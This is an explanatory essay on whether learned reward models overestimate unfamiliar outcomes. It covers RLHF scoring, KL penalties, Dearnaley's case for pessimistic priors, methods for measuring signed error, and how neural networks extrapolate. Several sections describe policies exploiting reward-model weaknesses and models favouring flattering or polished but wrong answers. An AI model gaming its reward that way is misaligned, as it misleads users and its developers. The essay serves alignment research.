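# Do learned reward models overestimate the value of unfamiliar outcomes?

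## The claim, and the reward models it concerns

A reward model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, or a description of some outcome, and returns a single number predicting how much people would value it. A language model in training may produce millions of answers, and having people grade them all would be too slow and expensive, so developers collect human judgments on a sample and train a reward model to predict the rest.

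*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed reward modeling as a general approach to AI alignment, the problem of building systems that act as their users intend. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and a separate system learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. For language models, this approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) now treats it as one part of a longer process, alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a computer can check.

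The network's predictions should be good where it was trained on many similar cases. Some alignment researchers argue that elsewhere it systematically scores strange outputs and outcomes too high. They conclude that an AI system should assume the worst about anything unfamiliar. The practical effect of that rule would depend on where the scores come from and how developers use them.

### Learning from comparisons

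People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, so most reward models learn from pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the longer answer. A training set consists of many such records, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

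To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It says that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

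Developers usually build the network from a language model. They replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response into a single score. (In LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, that representation is a list of 4,096 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them.) For each pair in training, the network computes two scores, the formula turns the gap between them into a probability for the choice the person made, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the network scores the Ramaphosa answer one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores that answer one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the training algorithm makes a larger change to the network's weights to raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's. Lambert notes that developers commonly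 go through the data only once, because more passes risk overfitting, where the network fits the training pairs more closely but does worse on new ones.

Under this procedure, only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to every score leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so a score of 7 on its own is neither high nor low. Liu and colleagues advise either fixing a zero point by convention or using the scores only for comparisons and rankings. The loss also covers only the pairs in the dataset, so the score for a response unlike any of them depends on how the network extrapolates. The output is a single number with no margin of error, so a 7 for a bizarre answer looks the same as a 7 for an ordinary one.

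The standard formula also uses a single set of preferences to represent everyone who judged the pairs. When the judges' preferences differ, the scores can be biased even on familiar material.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. Lambert says that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which devote extra computation to each query, often use related techniques. Rejection sampling is similar, but developers then train the language model on the highest-scoring answers, often picking from 10 to 30 or more candidates for each prompt.

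Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the system that writes the answers, which the field calls the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift a long way from the model it started as and end up exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. Developers therefore add a KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler), a charge for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

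average of r(y) − τ · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where y is an answer and τ sets how heavy the charge is. The KL term is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of a ratio: how probable the answer is under the policy, divided by how probable it was under the starting model. Take an answer that the starting model would have given once in a thousand tries and the policy now gives once in ten. The ratio is 100 and its logarithm is about 4.6, so with τ at 0.5 that answer costs 2.3 points. As of 2026 most RLHF systems include some version of this charge.

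The policy that does best under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With τ at 0.5, an extra point of score makes an answer about seven times as likely relative to the others, whether or not the answer deserved the point.

The recommended remedy for overestimation is a pessimism penalty, an amount subtracted from the predicted reward because the prediction is uncertain or the input is unfamiliar. It is easy to confuse with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for answers that the starting model would seldom have written, regardless of how accurate the reward model's prediction is. If an answer is ordinary for the language model but unlike anything the reward model was trained on, a pessimism penalty would apply, but a KL penalty would have little effect.

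### Dearnaley's version of the claim

Roger Dearnaley, who writes on AI alignment, made the claim in a comment on an essay by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. The essay considered an AI system with no fixed objective, which keeps a range of hypotheses about what people want and narrows them down by watching and asking. Dearnaley argued that such a system needs a starting assumption about how people would value states of the world far from any it has observed, because it has almost no evidence about this.

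He recommended that the system presume an unfamiliar state is worse than familiar ones. It should treat the state's value as highly uncertain, with nearly all of the uncertainty on the downside. The state could be anything from bad to catastrophic, including human extinction, and is very unlikely to be an improvement. He reasoned that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so a large change will probably make something worse. The system should keep this presumption even if the new state sounds good to the people it asks, since they may have no experience of it either.

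This puts a burden of proof on unfamiliar plans without forbidding them. On Dearnaley's account, before moving people to Mars, the system should study the rockets, the life support, and whether people would be happy living in a city there. For that last question, it should have much better evidence than people saying that Mars sounds fun.

He made a separate point in the same comment that also applies to familiar states. A system that compares a very large number of options by their estimated value will tend to choose one it has overrated. He wanted it to rank options by a cautious lower estimate instead of by the average. Shah replied that he had no good idea how to calculate that correction.

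Dearnaley developed the argument in later posts. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* concerns a future AI system that can do scientific research at least as well as skilled people while learning what humans prefer. He argues that any such system must recognise where its models of the world stop working. It can take a calculated gamble when it is sure it has the right model and the model gives definite odds, but it should lean towards pessimism when it does not know which model is right, because the odds it calculates may rest on little more than its initial guesses. In practice, it would mostly keep to outcomes where it can trust both its physical predictions and its predictions of what people will value. For a neural network, he equates leaving the range where it works with leaving its training distribution, which extends his argument about an ideal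 reasoner to reward models.

The post allows an exception to the rule that most disturbances make a well-ordered place worse. A few starting points are so bad that even a random disturbance would improve them. His example is a minefield, where grenades thrown at random would set off some of the mines and leave the ground safer to cross. In such places, the pessimism would have to become optimism. He thinks they are rare and that it generally takes someone with opposing aims to create one.

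Dearnaley's ideal reasoner has a range of possible values for each outcome and can consider the lowest ones, but a standard reward model returns only one number. Anyone who wants to apply his advice to such a model must either get the uncertainty from somewhere else, for instance by training several reward models separately (an ensemble) and measuring how much they disagree, or build in the pessimism from the start.

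### The argument, premise by premise

Dearnaley does not number his steps, and other people who favour this kind of caution rely on some of them more than others. Laid end to end, the argument runs:

1. A reward model's errors grow as its inputs become less familiar.
2. Those errors lean towards overestimation, so that the predicted value of an unfamiliar input tends to be higher than its true value.
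3. True value tends to fall as outcomes move away from the status quo, meaning the present state of the world or the ordinary behaviour against which one compares a change.
4. Selection, which means choosing an output because its predicted score is high, picks out the overestimates.
5. Therefore an AI system should start from an asymmetric prior, the assumption that an unfamiliar outcome is more likely to be much worse than much better than the status quo, or should subtract a pessimism penalty from its predicted reward.

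Parts of this claim predate Dearnaley's comment. Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 that machine learning models typically give meaningful predictions only for inputs similar to their training data. They considered this a serious problem for reward models in particular, because a good reward model should guide a system towards valuable things it has never tried and away from harmful ones. They also described how a system can exploit a reward function that mistakenly gives high reward to bad behaviour. Neither observation establishes whether reward models tend to overestimate or underestimate unfamiliar outcomes when no system is exploiting their errors.

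The premises also concern different things, so evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The premises that errors grow and that they tend to be overestimates are about neural networks. The premise that big changes usually do harm is about the world and doesn't depend on reward models. The effect of selection depends on how many options a system compares and how much weight it gives to the scores.

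Imagine a household robot that cooks for a family and uses a reward model to predict how much they will enjoy each dinner. The family's usual dishes are worth 5 points on average, and the model's predictions for them are rarely off by more than half a point. The robot is now considering a stew of wild mushrooms from the garden, which nobody in the house has tried.

Suppose the model's predictions for dishes like this are typically off by 4 points, too low as often as too high. Its errors have grown with unfamiliarity without becoming biased in either direction. Or suppose it predicts a 7 for such dishes, but the family would like them about as much as their usual dinners. The model then overestimates the dishes, but the family is no worse off for trying them, since they have an ordinary evening instead of the splendid one it predicted.

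True value can also drop without the model overestimating it. Suppose the untried stews are really worth only 2 on average, because some of the mushrooms are poisonous, and the model scores them 1 because its training text is full of warnings about wild mushrooms. Their true value is lower than that of the status quo, consistent with the third premise, but the model underestimates it. An assistant that follows the scores will avoid the mushrooms without needing a penalty. If the model instead scored each of these stews as accurately as it scores a roast chicken, true value would still have dropped, but the model's errors would not have grown.

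Selection is also a separate issue. If the assistant uses the model whose large errors balance out to score forty untried dishes, and cooks the one with the highest score, that dish probably owes some of its lead to an error in its favour, even though the model has no general tendency to overrate new food. A model that overrates everything new still does so when the family choose their own dinners without looking at the scores, but its overestimates then have no effect on what anyone eats.

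The household example shows how the two remedies in the conclusion differ. If untried stews really are worse than the usual dinners, an asymmetric prior gives the assistant a true belief about stews. If they are just as good and the trouble comes from picking the highest of forty scores, that prior would be a false belief, though a penalty on uncertain scores might still improve the choice. Either remedy works against an unfamiliar option that happens to be excellent. Leike and colleagues wanted reward models to leave room for ideas like move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned a game of Go in favour of the program AlphaGo. A mushroom stew that would have been the family's best dinner in years loses as many points as an equally unfamiliar one that would put them in hospital, until the assistant finds a safe way to tell them apart.

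## What overestimation means and how to measure it

We can call the robot's prediction of 7 for an untried dish too high because the family's enjoyment had a fixed scale, on which their usual dinners were worth 5. Most reward models have no such scale, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

The constant can even differ from one prompt to the next, since each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. A reward model might add 50 points to every answer about Mars and take 50 from every answer about gardening, and it would predict people's choices between two answers just as well. Statisticians call such scores "not identifiable", as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore treats Bradley–Terry scores as meaningful only within one prompt.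 So a high score for a strange answer is not by itself an overestimate, and neither is a higher average score on strange prompts than on ordinary ones.

### Signed error

The constant disappears if one compares the response with a reference response, an ordinary answer to the same prompt. The signed error is then the predicted gap between the two minus the true gap:

error in the gap = [r(y) − r(ref)] − [v(y) − v(ref)]

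Here y is the response, ref is the reference and v is the true value, measured in the same units as the scores. A positive result is an overestimate and a negative result is an underestimate.

Nobody can read v directly off a person, so it is usually more practical to work with win rates, meaning how often people prefer the response to the reference:

error in the win rate = σ(r(y) − r(ref)) − observed win rate

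If a response scores 1.5 points above the reference, the formula predicts that people will prefer it 82% of the time. If they actually prefer it 60% of the time, the reward model overestimates the response by 22 percentage points. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the model underestimates it by 8 percentage points.

Which mistake looks worse can depend on whether we measure the error in win rates or in score gaps. In the first case, the actual win rate of 60% corresponds to a true gap of about 0.4, so the gap is off by 1.1 points. If another response scores 5 points above the reference, its predicted win rate is 99.3%. If its actual win rate is 97%, the win rate is off by only about 2 percentage points, but the gap is off by 1.5 points, which is more than in the first case. Win rates are easier to interpret, but the gap matters more in reinforcement learning because the policy is trained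 to maximize the raw score.

Overestimating a response relative to the reference is the same as underestimating the reference relative to the response, and if the reward model overrates both by the same amount, the measured error is zero. The reference should therefore be something the model is known to score accurately.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had a natural reference available. They trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, and each post came with a summary by the person who wrote it. They shifted the reward model's scores so that these human summaries averaged zero, and asked people to compare the policy's summaries with them. They could then plot the predicted win rate next to the real one. (One shift for the whole dataset doesn't remove a separate constant for each post. Subtracting the score of that post's own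 reference does.)

Some reward models need no reference because their scores can be interpreted directly. For example, a process reward model's score for each step of a solution can be read as the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested this reading by having a language model finish each partial solution many times and counting how often it reached the correct answer. If the score is 0.8 and 30% of the attempts succeed, the signed error is +0.5.

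### Why accuracy and calibration do not show the direction

Most studies of reward models on unfamiliar inputs measure something other than overestimation. An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), tested a reward model on the English summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues, which resembled its training data. It then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

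The reward model scored the human-preferred summary higher in 72.3% of pairs when both posts and summaries were in English. This accuracy was 70.3% when only the posts were translated, 65.7% when only the summaries were translated, and 64.4% when both were.

They also measured expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by the model's confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The error was 14.5% in English, 10.8% with only the posts translated, and 20.0% with only the summaries translated.

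The reward model did worse on translated summaries, but we can't tell from this whether it overrated them, underrated them or did neither, because both summaries in each pair were in the same language. If a reward model scored every French summary 3 points too high or too low, the error would cancel when it compared two French summaries, and its accuracy and calibration error would be the same as without the bias. To find the direction of any bias, one would have to pair French summaries with English ones and ask bilingual readers which they prefer.

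LeVine and colleagues described the reward model as overconfident on moderately unfamiliar responses, which is different from overestimating their value. They measured confidence as the probability the model gives to the response it scores higher. If that probability averages 80% but the model is right 65% of the time, it exaggerates the difference between the two responses. This is an error in their relative values, so it doesn't show that the model rates both too highly.

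A reward model can be overconfident and still underestimate an answer. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration errors, calls a model overconfident when the outcome it favours is less likely than it predicted. Suppose a reward model gives an answer a 10% chance of being right, when such answers are right 30% of the time. The model is overconfident by this definition because it predicted a 90% chance that the answer was wrong, when the actual rate is 70%, yet it has underestimated the answer's chance of being right.

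A second experiment by LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted words in the summaries at random. Moderate damage lowered the reward model's accuracy faster than its confidence. Heavy damage lowered its confidence too, and the model became better calibrated than on intact text. A model that gives two gibberish summaries equal odds of being preferred can count as well calibrated, but it might still score both above a decent summary. The researchers also warned that people's original preferences may not apply to the most heavily damaged text, so there were no reliable labels for judging the model on it.

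It is not hard to measure the direction of the error as well as its size. *SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for software engineering, compares predicted and actual success rates at each score level, which shows where the model overestimates success. Expected calibration error averages only the sizes of these differences, so it doesn't distinguish overestimation from underestimation.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made a comparison similar to the one above. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, and counted how often reward models scored the rewritten version above the base version. For 100 pairs per feature, they asked three people which version they preferred. The reward model's rate minus the human rate is a signed measure. They also reported an unsigned measure, the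 share of pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human majority.

The reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on a substantial share of individual pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people, so their disagreements with people, unlike the reward models', leaned toward flattery.

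This method can mislead because it counts only which version scored higher. If a reward model correctly gave every rewritten answer a 60% chance of being preferred to the original, it would score all of them higher. Its rate would then be 100%, and it would seem to overrate them by 40 points. Averaging the predicted probabilities avoids this.

### What "unfamiliar" means

A French summary is unfamiliar in the sense that it is unlike the comparisons the reward model learned from. People also use "unfamiliar" for things outside the knowledge of the base model (the language model that developers turned into the reward model) and for things far from what people have experienced. An input can be unfamiliar in one of these senses and familiar in the others.

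- **Unlike the comparison data.** One of the Reddit posts is by a young man who wants tips for a first date at the beach. A French summary of it is new to a reward model trained on English comparisons. But LeVine and colleagues suspect that their base model had learned how languages correspond during its original training, and most people know what a first date is.
- **Beyond the base model's knowledge.** Take a question about who the South African president is, asked after an election that took place once the base model's training had ended. The comparison data may be full of such questions, and any South African could answer it. The reward model has no way of knowing which name is right.
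- **Far from the world people have lived in.** A base model has read plenty about rockets and Martian cities, and its comparison data may include dozens of essays on the subject. Nobody has lived in such a city, so even the people who judged the essays could be wrong about what it would be like.

Dearnaley's argument is mainly about the Mars case. Almost all the experiments test inputs unlike the comparison data, because researchers can create those by changing the language, topic or style. Their results carry over to Mars only if the same thing goes wrong in both cases, which isn't obvious. A reward model might extrapolate perfectly from its comparisons to what people would say about Mars, and those people might still be wrong.

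*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, such as mathematics, the choice of base model made more difference than the comparison data. An experimenter who measures only how far an input is from the comparison data may therefore be measuring the wrong thing.

### Which outputs to average over

A reward model's average error also depends on which outputs it is measured on. Researchers can sample outputs without looking at their scores, for instance from a language model that has never trained on those scores. They can also sample from a policy that has trained on the scores, or keep only high-scoring outputs, as in best-of-N.

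Suppose the comparisons contained only plain answers. A language model that has never trained on the scores writes plain answers 80% of the time, garbled ones 15% of the time, and flattering ones 5% of the time. The reward model is accurate about plain answers, underestimates the win rate of garbled ones by 10 percentage points, and overestimates the win rate of flattering ones by 30. The average error over everything this language model writes is zero, because 15% of −10 and 5% of +30 cancel.

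Training on these scores teaches the policy to flatter. If 40% of its answers flatter the user and the rest are plain, the average error is +12. If a developer draws 16 answers for each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, nearly every answer users see will be flattering and the average error will be close to +30, even though the reward model is the same in all three cases.

A reward model can also overestimate unfamiliar text in unselected outputs without any practical effect. For example, a model might be right about flattery but give garbled answers a 25% chance of beating the reference, when their real chance is 5%. This adds 3 points of overestimation across unselected outputs. But garbled answers still get the lowest scores, so a trained policy stops writing them and best-of-N doesn't select them.

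As with the forty untried dishes, the average error for selected outputs can be above zero even if the reward model doesn't overrate any type of answer.

A good result on one sample therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that differences between scores predicted people's choices well on data like the training data. They trusted this only within the range of scores they had checked, and policies trained towards much higher scores did have problems.

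### Setting up a test

Testing the claim requires choosing, in order, what counts as the truth, a reference, a measure of distance, and the samples. Any of these choices can produce a false result.

Human judgments are the most direct source of truth for ordinary text, but they are expensive to collect. If the true win rate is 60%, 400 judgments give a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 percentage points, and the test needs that many for every sample at every distance. Many experiments therefore replace people with a "gold" model, a larger reward model whose scores are defined as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (a measure of a network's size) to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on the labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting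 scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion.

The gold model may share the errors that the test is meant to detect. If the gold model and the reward model both overrate confident nonsense by 2 points, the measured error is zero. Bai and colleagues worried about this in their own check. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and used one to test policies trained against the other. Their reward models strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong account of US presidential elections to an honest "I don't know", and a model trained on the other half of the same data could easily have made the same mistake. Checkable answers avoid the problem, but few tasks outside mathematics and programming have them.

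Once we have true values and an ordinary response to use as the reference, we need to put the scores on a common scale. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, point out that each reward model has its own scale, so the gap between a response's score and the reference's score isn't comparable across models. Suppose a model's gaps are all twice as large as they should be. It will overestimate every response that is better than the reference and underestimate every response that is worse. If the unfamiliar responses in the test happen to be better than the reference, the model will seem to be biased towards the unfamiliar.

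The remedy is to find one multiplier that makes the predicted win rates correct on familiar pairs, and then use the same multiplier for unfamiliar responses. Fitting it again on the unfamiliar responses could remove part of the error the test is meant to find. Gao and colleagues made a similar correction. They had labeled the response with the higher gold-model score as the clear winner of every pair, even when the two scores were nearly equal, so the smaller models' probabilities needed rescaling.

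The measure of distance should match the sense of "unfamiliar" being studied. The share of words randomly changed in a text is a crude measure of how much it differs from the comparison data. For policies, researchers often use KL divergence, the quantity used in the KL penalty, but it doesn't measure how far the answers are from the comparisons. It is also a poor way to compare methods. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of N answers, has a KL of only about 6 when N is 1,000, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL for a similar improvement. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to quality, which raises the KL without affecting the predicted or true reward.

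A distance measure that depends on the scores is worse still. LeVine and colleagues proposed a detector of unfamiliar inputs that treats a pair as more familiar the higher its two scores are. It was better than chance at spotting translated responses. But if a test used it to measure distance, any response the reward model badly overrated would count as more familiar.

The hardest problem is that true value may change as outcomes become less familiar. Park and colleagues compared MATH500, a set of problems they treated as familiar to their process reward model, with AIME, a much harder competition. One of their language models, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved 80% of the MATH500 problems on a single attempt and 9% of the AIME problems. A predictor that always answered "50%" would underestimate Qwen's chances on MATH500 by 30 percentage points and overestimate them on AIME by 41, even though its predictions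 don't depend on the problems. When the true rate is 9%, an estimate can also be at most 9 points too low, but up to 91 points too high.

Park and colleagues' process reward model overestimated success on both sets. For solutions by Qwen-2.5-7B, overestimates made up 84% of its squared error on MATH500 and 97% on AIME. Its average squared overestimate rose from 0.08 on MATH500 to 0.28 on AIME. This is good evidence that the model was too optimistic about the harder problems, but weak evidence that unfamiliarity was the reason. A better comparison would use unfamiliar responses that people like about as much as the reference, so that the model could err in either direction. For example, it could compare correct solutions by an unusual method with correct solutions by the usual one.

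At each distance, the experimenter draws three samples: unselected outputs, the trained policy's outputs, and the highest-scoring outputs. The judges should not see the reward model's scores. The experimenter then plots signed error against distance, with a separate curve for each sample and the true win rate alongside.

If reward models overestimate unfamiliar outputs in general, the curve for unselected outputs will rise above zero as distance grows. If their errors grow with distance but average zero, individual points will scatter more widely around zero, the curve for unselected outputs will stay flat, and only the curve for selected outputs will rise. If the curve for unselected outputs falls below zero, the reward model already underestimates unfamiliar outputs, and a pessimism penalty would make that error larger.

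Even a flat curve can hide large errors, because errors in opposite directions can average out to near zero. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models tended to prefer text that went against stereotypes of race and religion, but text that fitted stereotypes of gender and profession, so the overall figure made the models look neutral. Separate curves for different kinds of unfamiliar output would reveal such errors.

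### What recent benchmarks report

The best-known benchmarks for reward models don't report signed error. RewardBench 2 gives a reward model four responses to each of 1,865 prompts, and in five of its six subject areas counts how often the one correct response gets the highest score. The sixth covers questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and also checks that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. The original RewardBench and RM-Bench also report accuracy, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), as does *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). RMGAP tests whether reward models can adapt to users with different tastes, and the best of 24 models picked the right response 49% of the time.

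Judging reward models by how well they rank responses is reasonable for choosing which one to use. Malik and colleagues tested 113 of them on picking the best of 16 answers, and those with higher RewardBench 2 scores generally did better, with a correlation of 0.87. But a reward model can rank four responses correctly and still greatly overestimate the value of the best one.

Some recent papers report calibration instead. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary conversations with users, reports an expected calibration error of 2.8% on part of RM-Bench, but this measure doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low. Some more specialised work does report signed errors. *RewardVerse* (2026) finds that predictions from reward models for video are on average 0.77 points higher than human ratings. They were too high on 15 of 16 qualities, most of all on pacing,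 and too low only on rhythm. The paper breaks the error down only by quality, so it doesn't show whether the error grows as the videos become less familiar.

Agnihotri and Kapoor write that DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 were all trained using language models as judges, but that their technical reports don't state whether the judges' scores were calibrated. In their own experiments, they compared a reward model's scores with the answer key while a policy was training on those scores. On a broad set of mathematics problems, the reward model's calibration error was about half that of a more conventional judge built from the same base model. In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy had mostly failed before training, the reward model gave the policy's answers a 28% chance of being right on average, but 17% were right.

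## What a network predicts for inputs unlike its training data

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that a network's predictions often move towards a single constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant, which might be 50%, for example, is roughly the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. If reward models behave this way, we can work out which unfamiliar outcomes they overestimate and which they underestimate.

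### Drift towards a constant

"Best" here means the lowest average loss on the training data:

constant = the c that minimises the average of loss(c, yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct output for training example i. The answer depends on the loss. With squared error it is the average label, so if the training outcomes are worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the constant is 0.5. For a classifier it is the frequency of each class: if 30% of the training photos show dogs, the constant gives "dog" a probability of 30%. Some networks predict a value together with a margin of error. Their constant is the average label with a margin as wide as the spread of the labels, so they should become less certain as inputs get stranger.

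Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks and transformers. The unfamiliar inputs included noisy photos, sketches of objects that the network had learned from photographs, and skin images from patients in another country. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The better the classifier separated them, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

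Only one of the datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews, was text. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to assign lower confidence to their wrong answers than to their correct ones, so some of the drift in that test may come from the choice of reviews.

Their explanation starts with a network's layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, then adds fixed numbers called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond to a fairly small set of patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so the multiplication produces smaller numbers, and the signal shrinks further with each layer. Near the last layer, little of the input is left, so the output depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input.

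Suppose the last layer adds 0.5 to the signal it receives. If a familiar outcome produces a signal of +0.4, the network predicts 0.9. If an unfamiliar outcome should produce the same signal but produces only +0.05, the network predicts 0.55.

The measurements fit this account. Signals in the later layers weakened as inputs became stranger. With the signal in a late layer set to zero, a network's calculated output was close to the constant. The same weakening appeared in a larger image network, and in networks with and without normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to a standard size. The networks that predict a margin of error gave larger margins for strange inputs, so the outputs were not simply getting smaller.

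The paper also proves a version of the result for idealised deep networks. In these networks, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It matches the constant only if those labels are typical of the whole training set, which is not guaranteed.

Predictions don't always drift toward the constant. The researchers made adversarial versions of handwritten digits, using small changes calculated to make a classifier fail. These produced stronger signals than ordinary digits and moved the predictions away from the constant, probably because the calculation finds inputs that line up with the network's weights. A policy that trains against a reward model also searches for inputs that produce a strong signal, so we can't assume that the drift protects against it.

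The other exception did not involve a search. When a network estimated people's ages from photos, blurring the photos moved its predictions towards the constant, but adding speckled noise made it predict higher and higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An input can be very unlike the training data overall and still contain something that resembles a feature the network scores highly.

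### Confident and linear extrapolation

The older view was that networks make confident mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for classifiers built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The output of such a network consists of straight pieces joined together, and the outermost pieces extend forever. As a result, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers brings the network's confidence in one of the classes close to 100%.

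Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the last straight piece of a ReLU network's predictions begins almost where the training data end. Along any direction from the origin, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the training range. Networks with smoother units can also diverge. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, whose predictions diverged on both sides rather than levelling off on one.

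Linear extrapolation can overestimate or underestimate. A network that has learned the square root of x for values from 0 to 1, and continues at the slope it had at the edge, predicts 5 at x = 9, where the true value is 3. If it has learned x² instead, it predicts 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. So linear extrapolation leads to overestimates when benefits tail off or reverse. For example, a reward model that learned from cakes with one to four spoonfuls of sugar, each better than the last, would predict that a whole bag makes a much better cake.

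*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) examined robot-control networks that learn from recordings to predict how much reward an action will eventually bring. In four standard datasets, the recorded actions averaged between 62% and 84% of the largest possible size, while the actions with the highest predicted value averaged between 95% and 99%. Adding layer normalisation hardly changed this.

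Layer normalisation limits how extreme the predictions can get. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one layer-normalisation layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within a finite bound, however far the input lies from the training data. In their small experiments, plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. But a prediction that is rising at the edge may level off near the top of its range instead of returning to the average, and it will then be too high for most inputs beyond the edge.

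For a reward model that scores text, drift towards a constant is a more plausible default than linear extrapolation, though the direct evidence from 2023 is limited to one dataset of reviews. The results on linear extrapolation mostly concern numerically large inputs. Hein and colleagues pointed out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Text has a similar limit. Each word or fragment enters a language model as a list of numbers from a fixed table, and normalisation layers rescale the numbers at every stage. A bizarre essay therefore gives the model a new combination of ordinary words, not unusually large numbers.

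### The constant minus the true value

Suppose the drift is complete, so that the reward model predicts the same c for every sufficiently unfamiliar outcome, and suppose it scores the reference response accurately. The signed error is then

signed error = c − v

where v is the outcome's true value. With a constant of 0.5, the model overestimates an unfamiliar outcome worth 0.2 by 0.3, and underestimates one worth 0.7 by 0.2.

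The model's average error over many unfamiliar outcomes is c minus their average true value. If the model is trained with squared error, c is the average value of the training examples, so the model overestimates unfamiliar outcomes on average only if they are worse on average than those examples. This links the second premise of the argument for pessimism to the third, because any average overestimation comes from the outcomes' lower true values, not from a built-in bias towards high predictions.

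Even that isn't quite enough, because the unfamiliar answers must be worse than the average training example, not just worse than the status quo. Developers deliberately train reward models on many bad answers. If half the training answers were wrong, c is 0.5. If a policy's ordinary answers are right 80% of the time and its unfamiliar ones 60%, the third premise is true because the unfamiliar answers are worse than the ordinary ones. The reward model still underestimates the unfamiliar answers by 0.1.

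Drift is usually partial. A simple way to picture this is to let a fraction s of the signal survive:

prediction = c + s(v − c)

signed error = (1 − s)(c − v)

With half the signal left, the network predicts 0.35 for the outcome worth 0.2 and 0.6 for the one worth 0.7. The errors are half as large as before, with the same signs. They grow as s falls towards zero, which supports the first premise, but the network overestimates outcomes worth less than the constant and underestimates those worth more.

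A pessimism penalty of 0.2, for example, lowers the constant prediction for both outcomes to 0.3. The error on the bad outcome shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, but the error on the good one doubles from −0.2 to −0.4.

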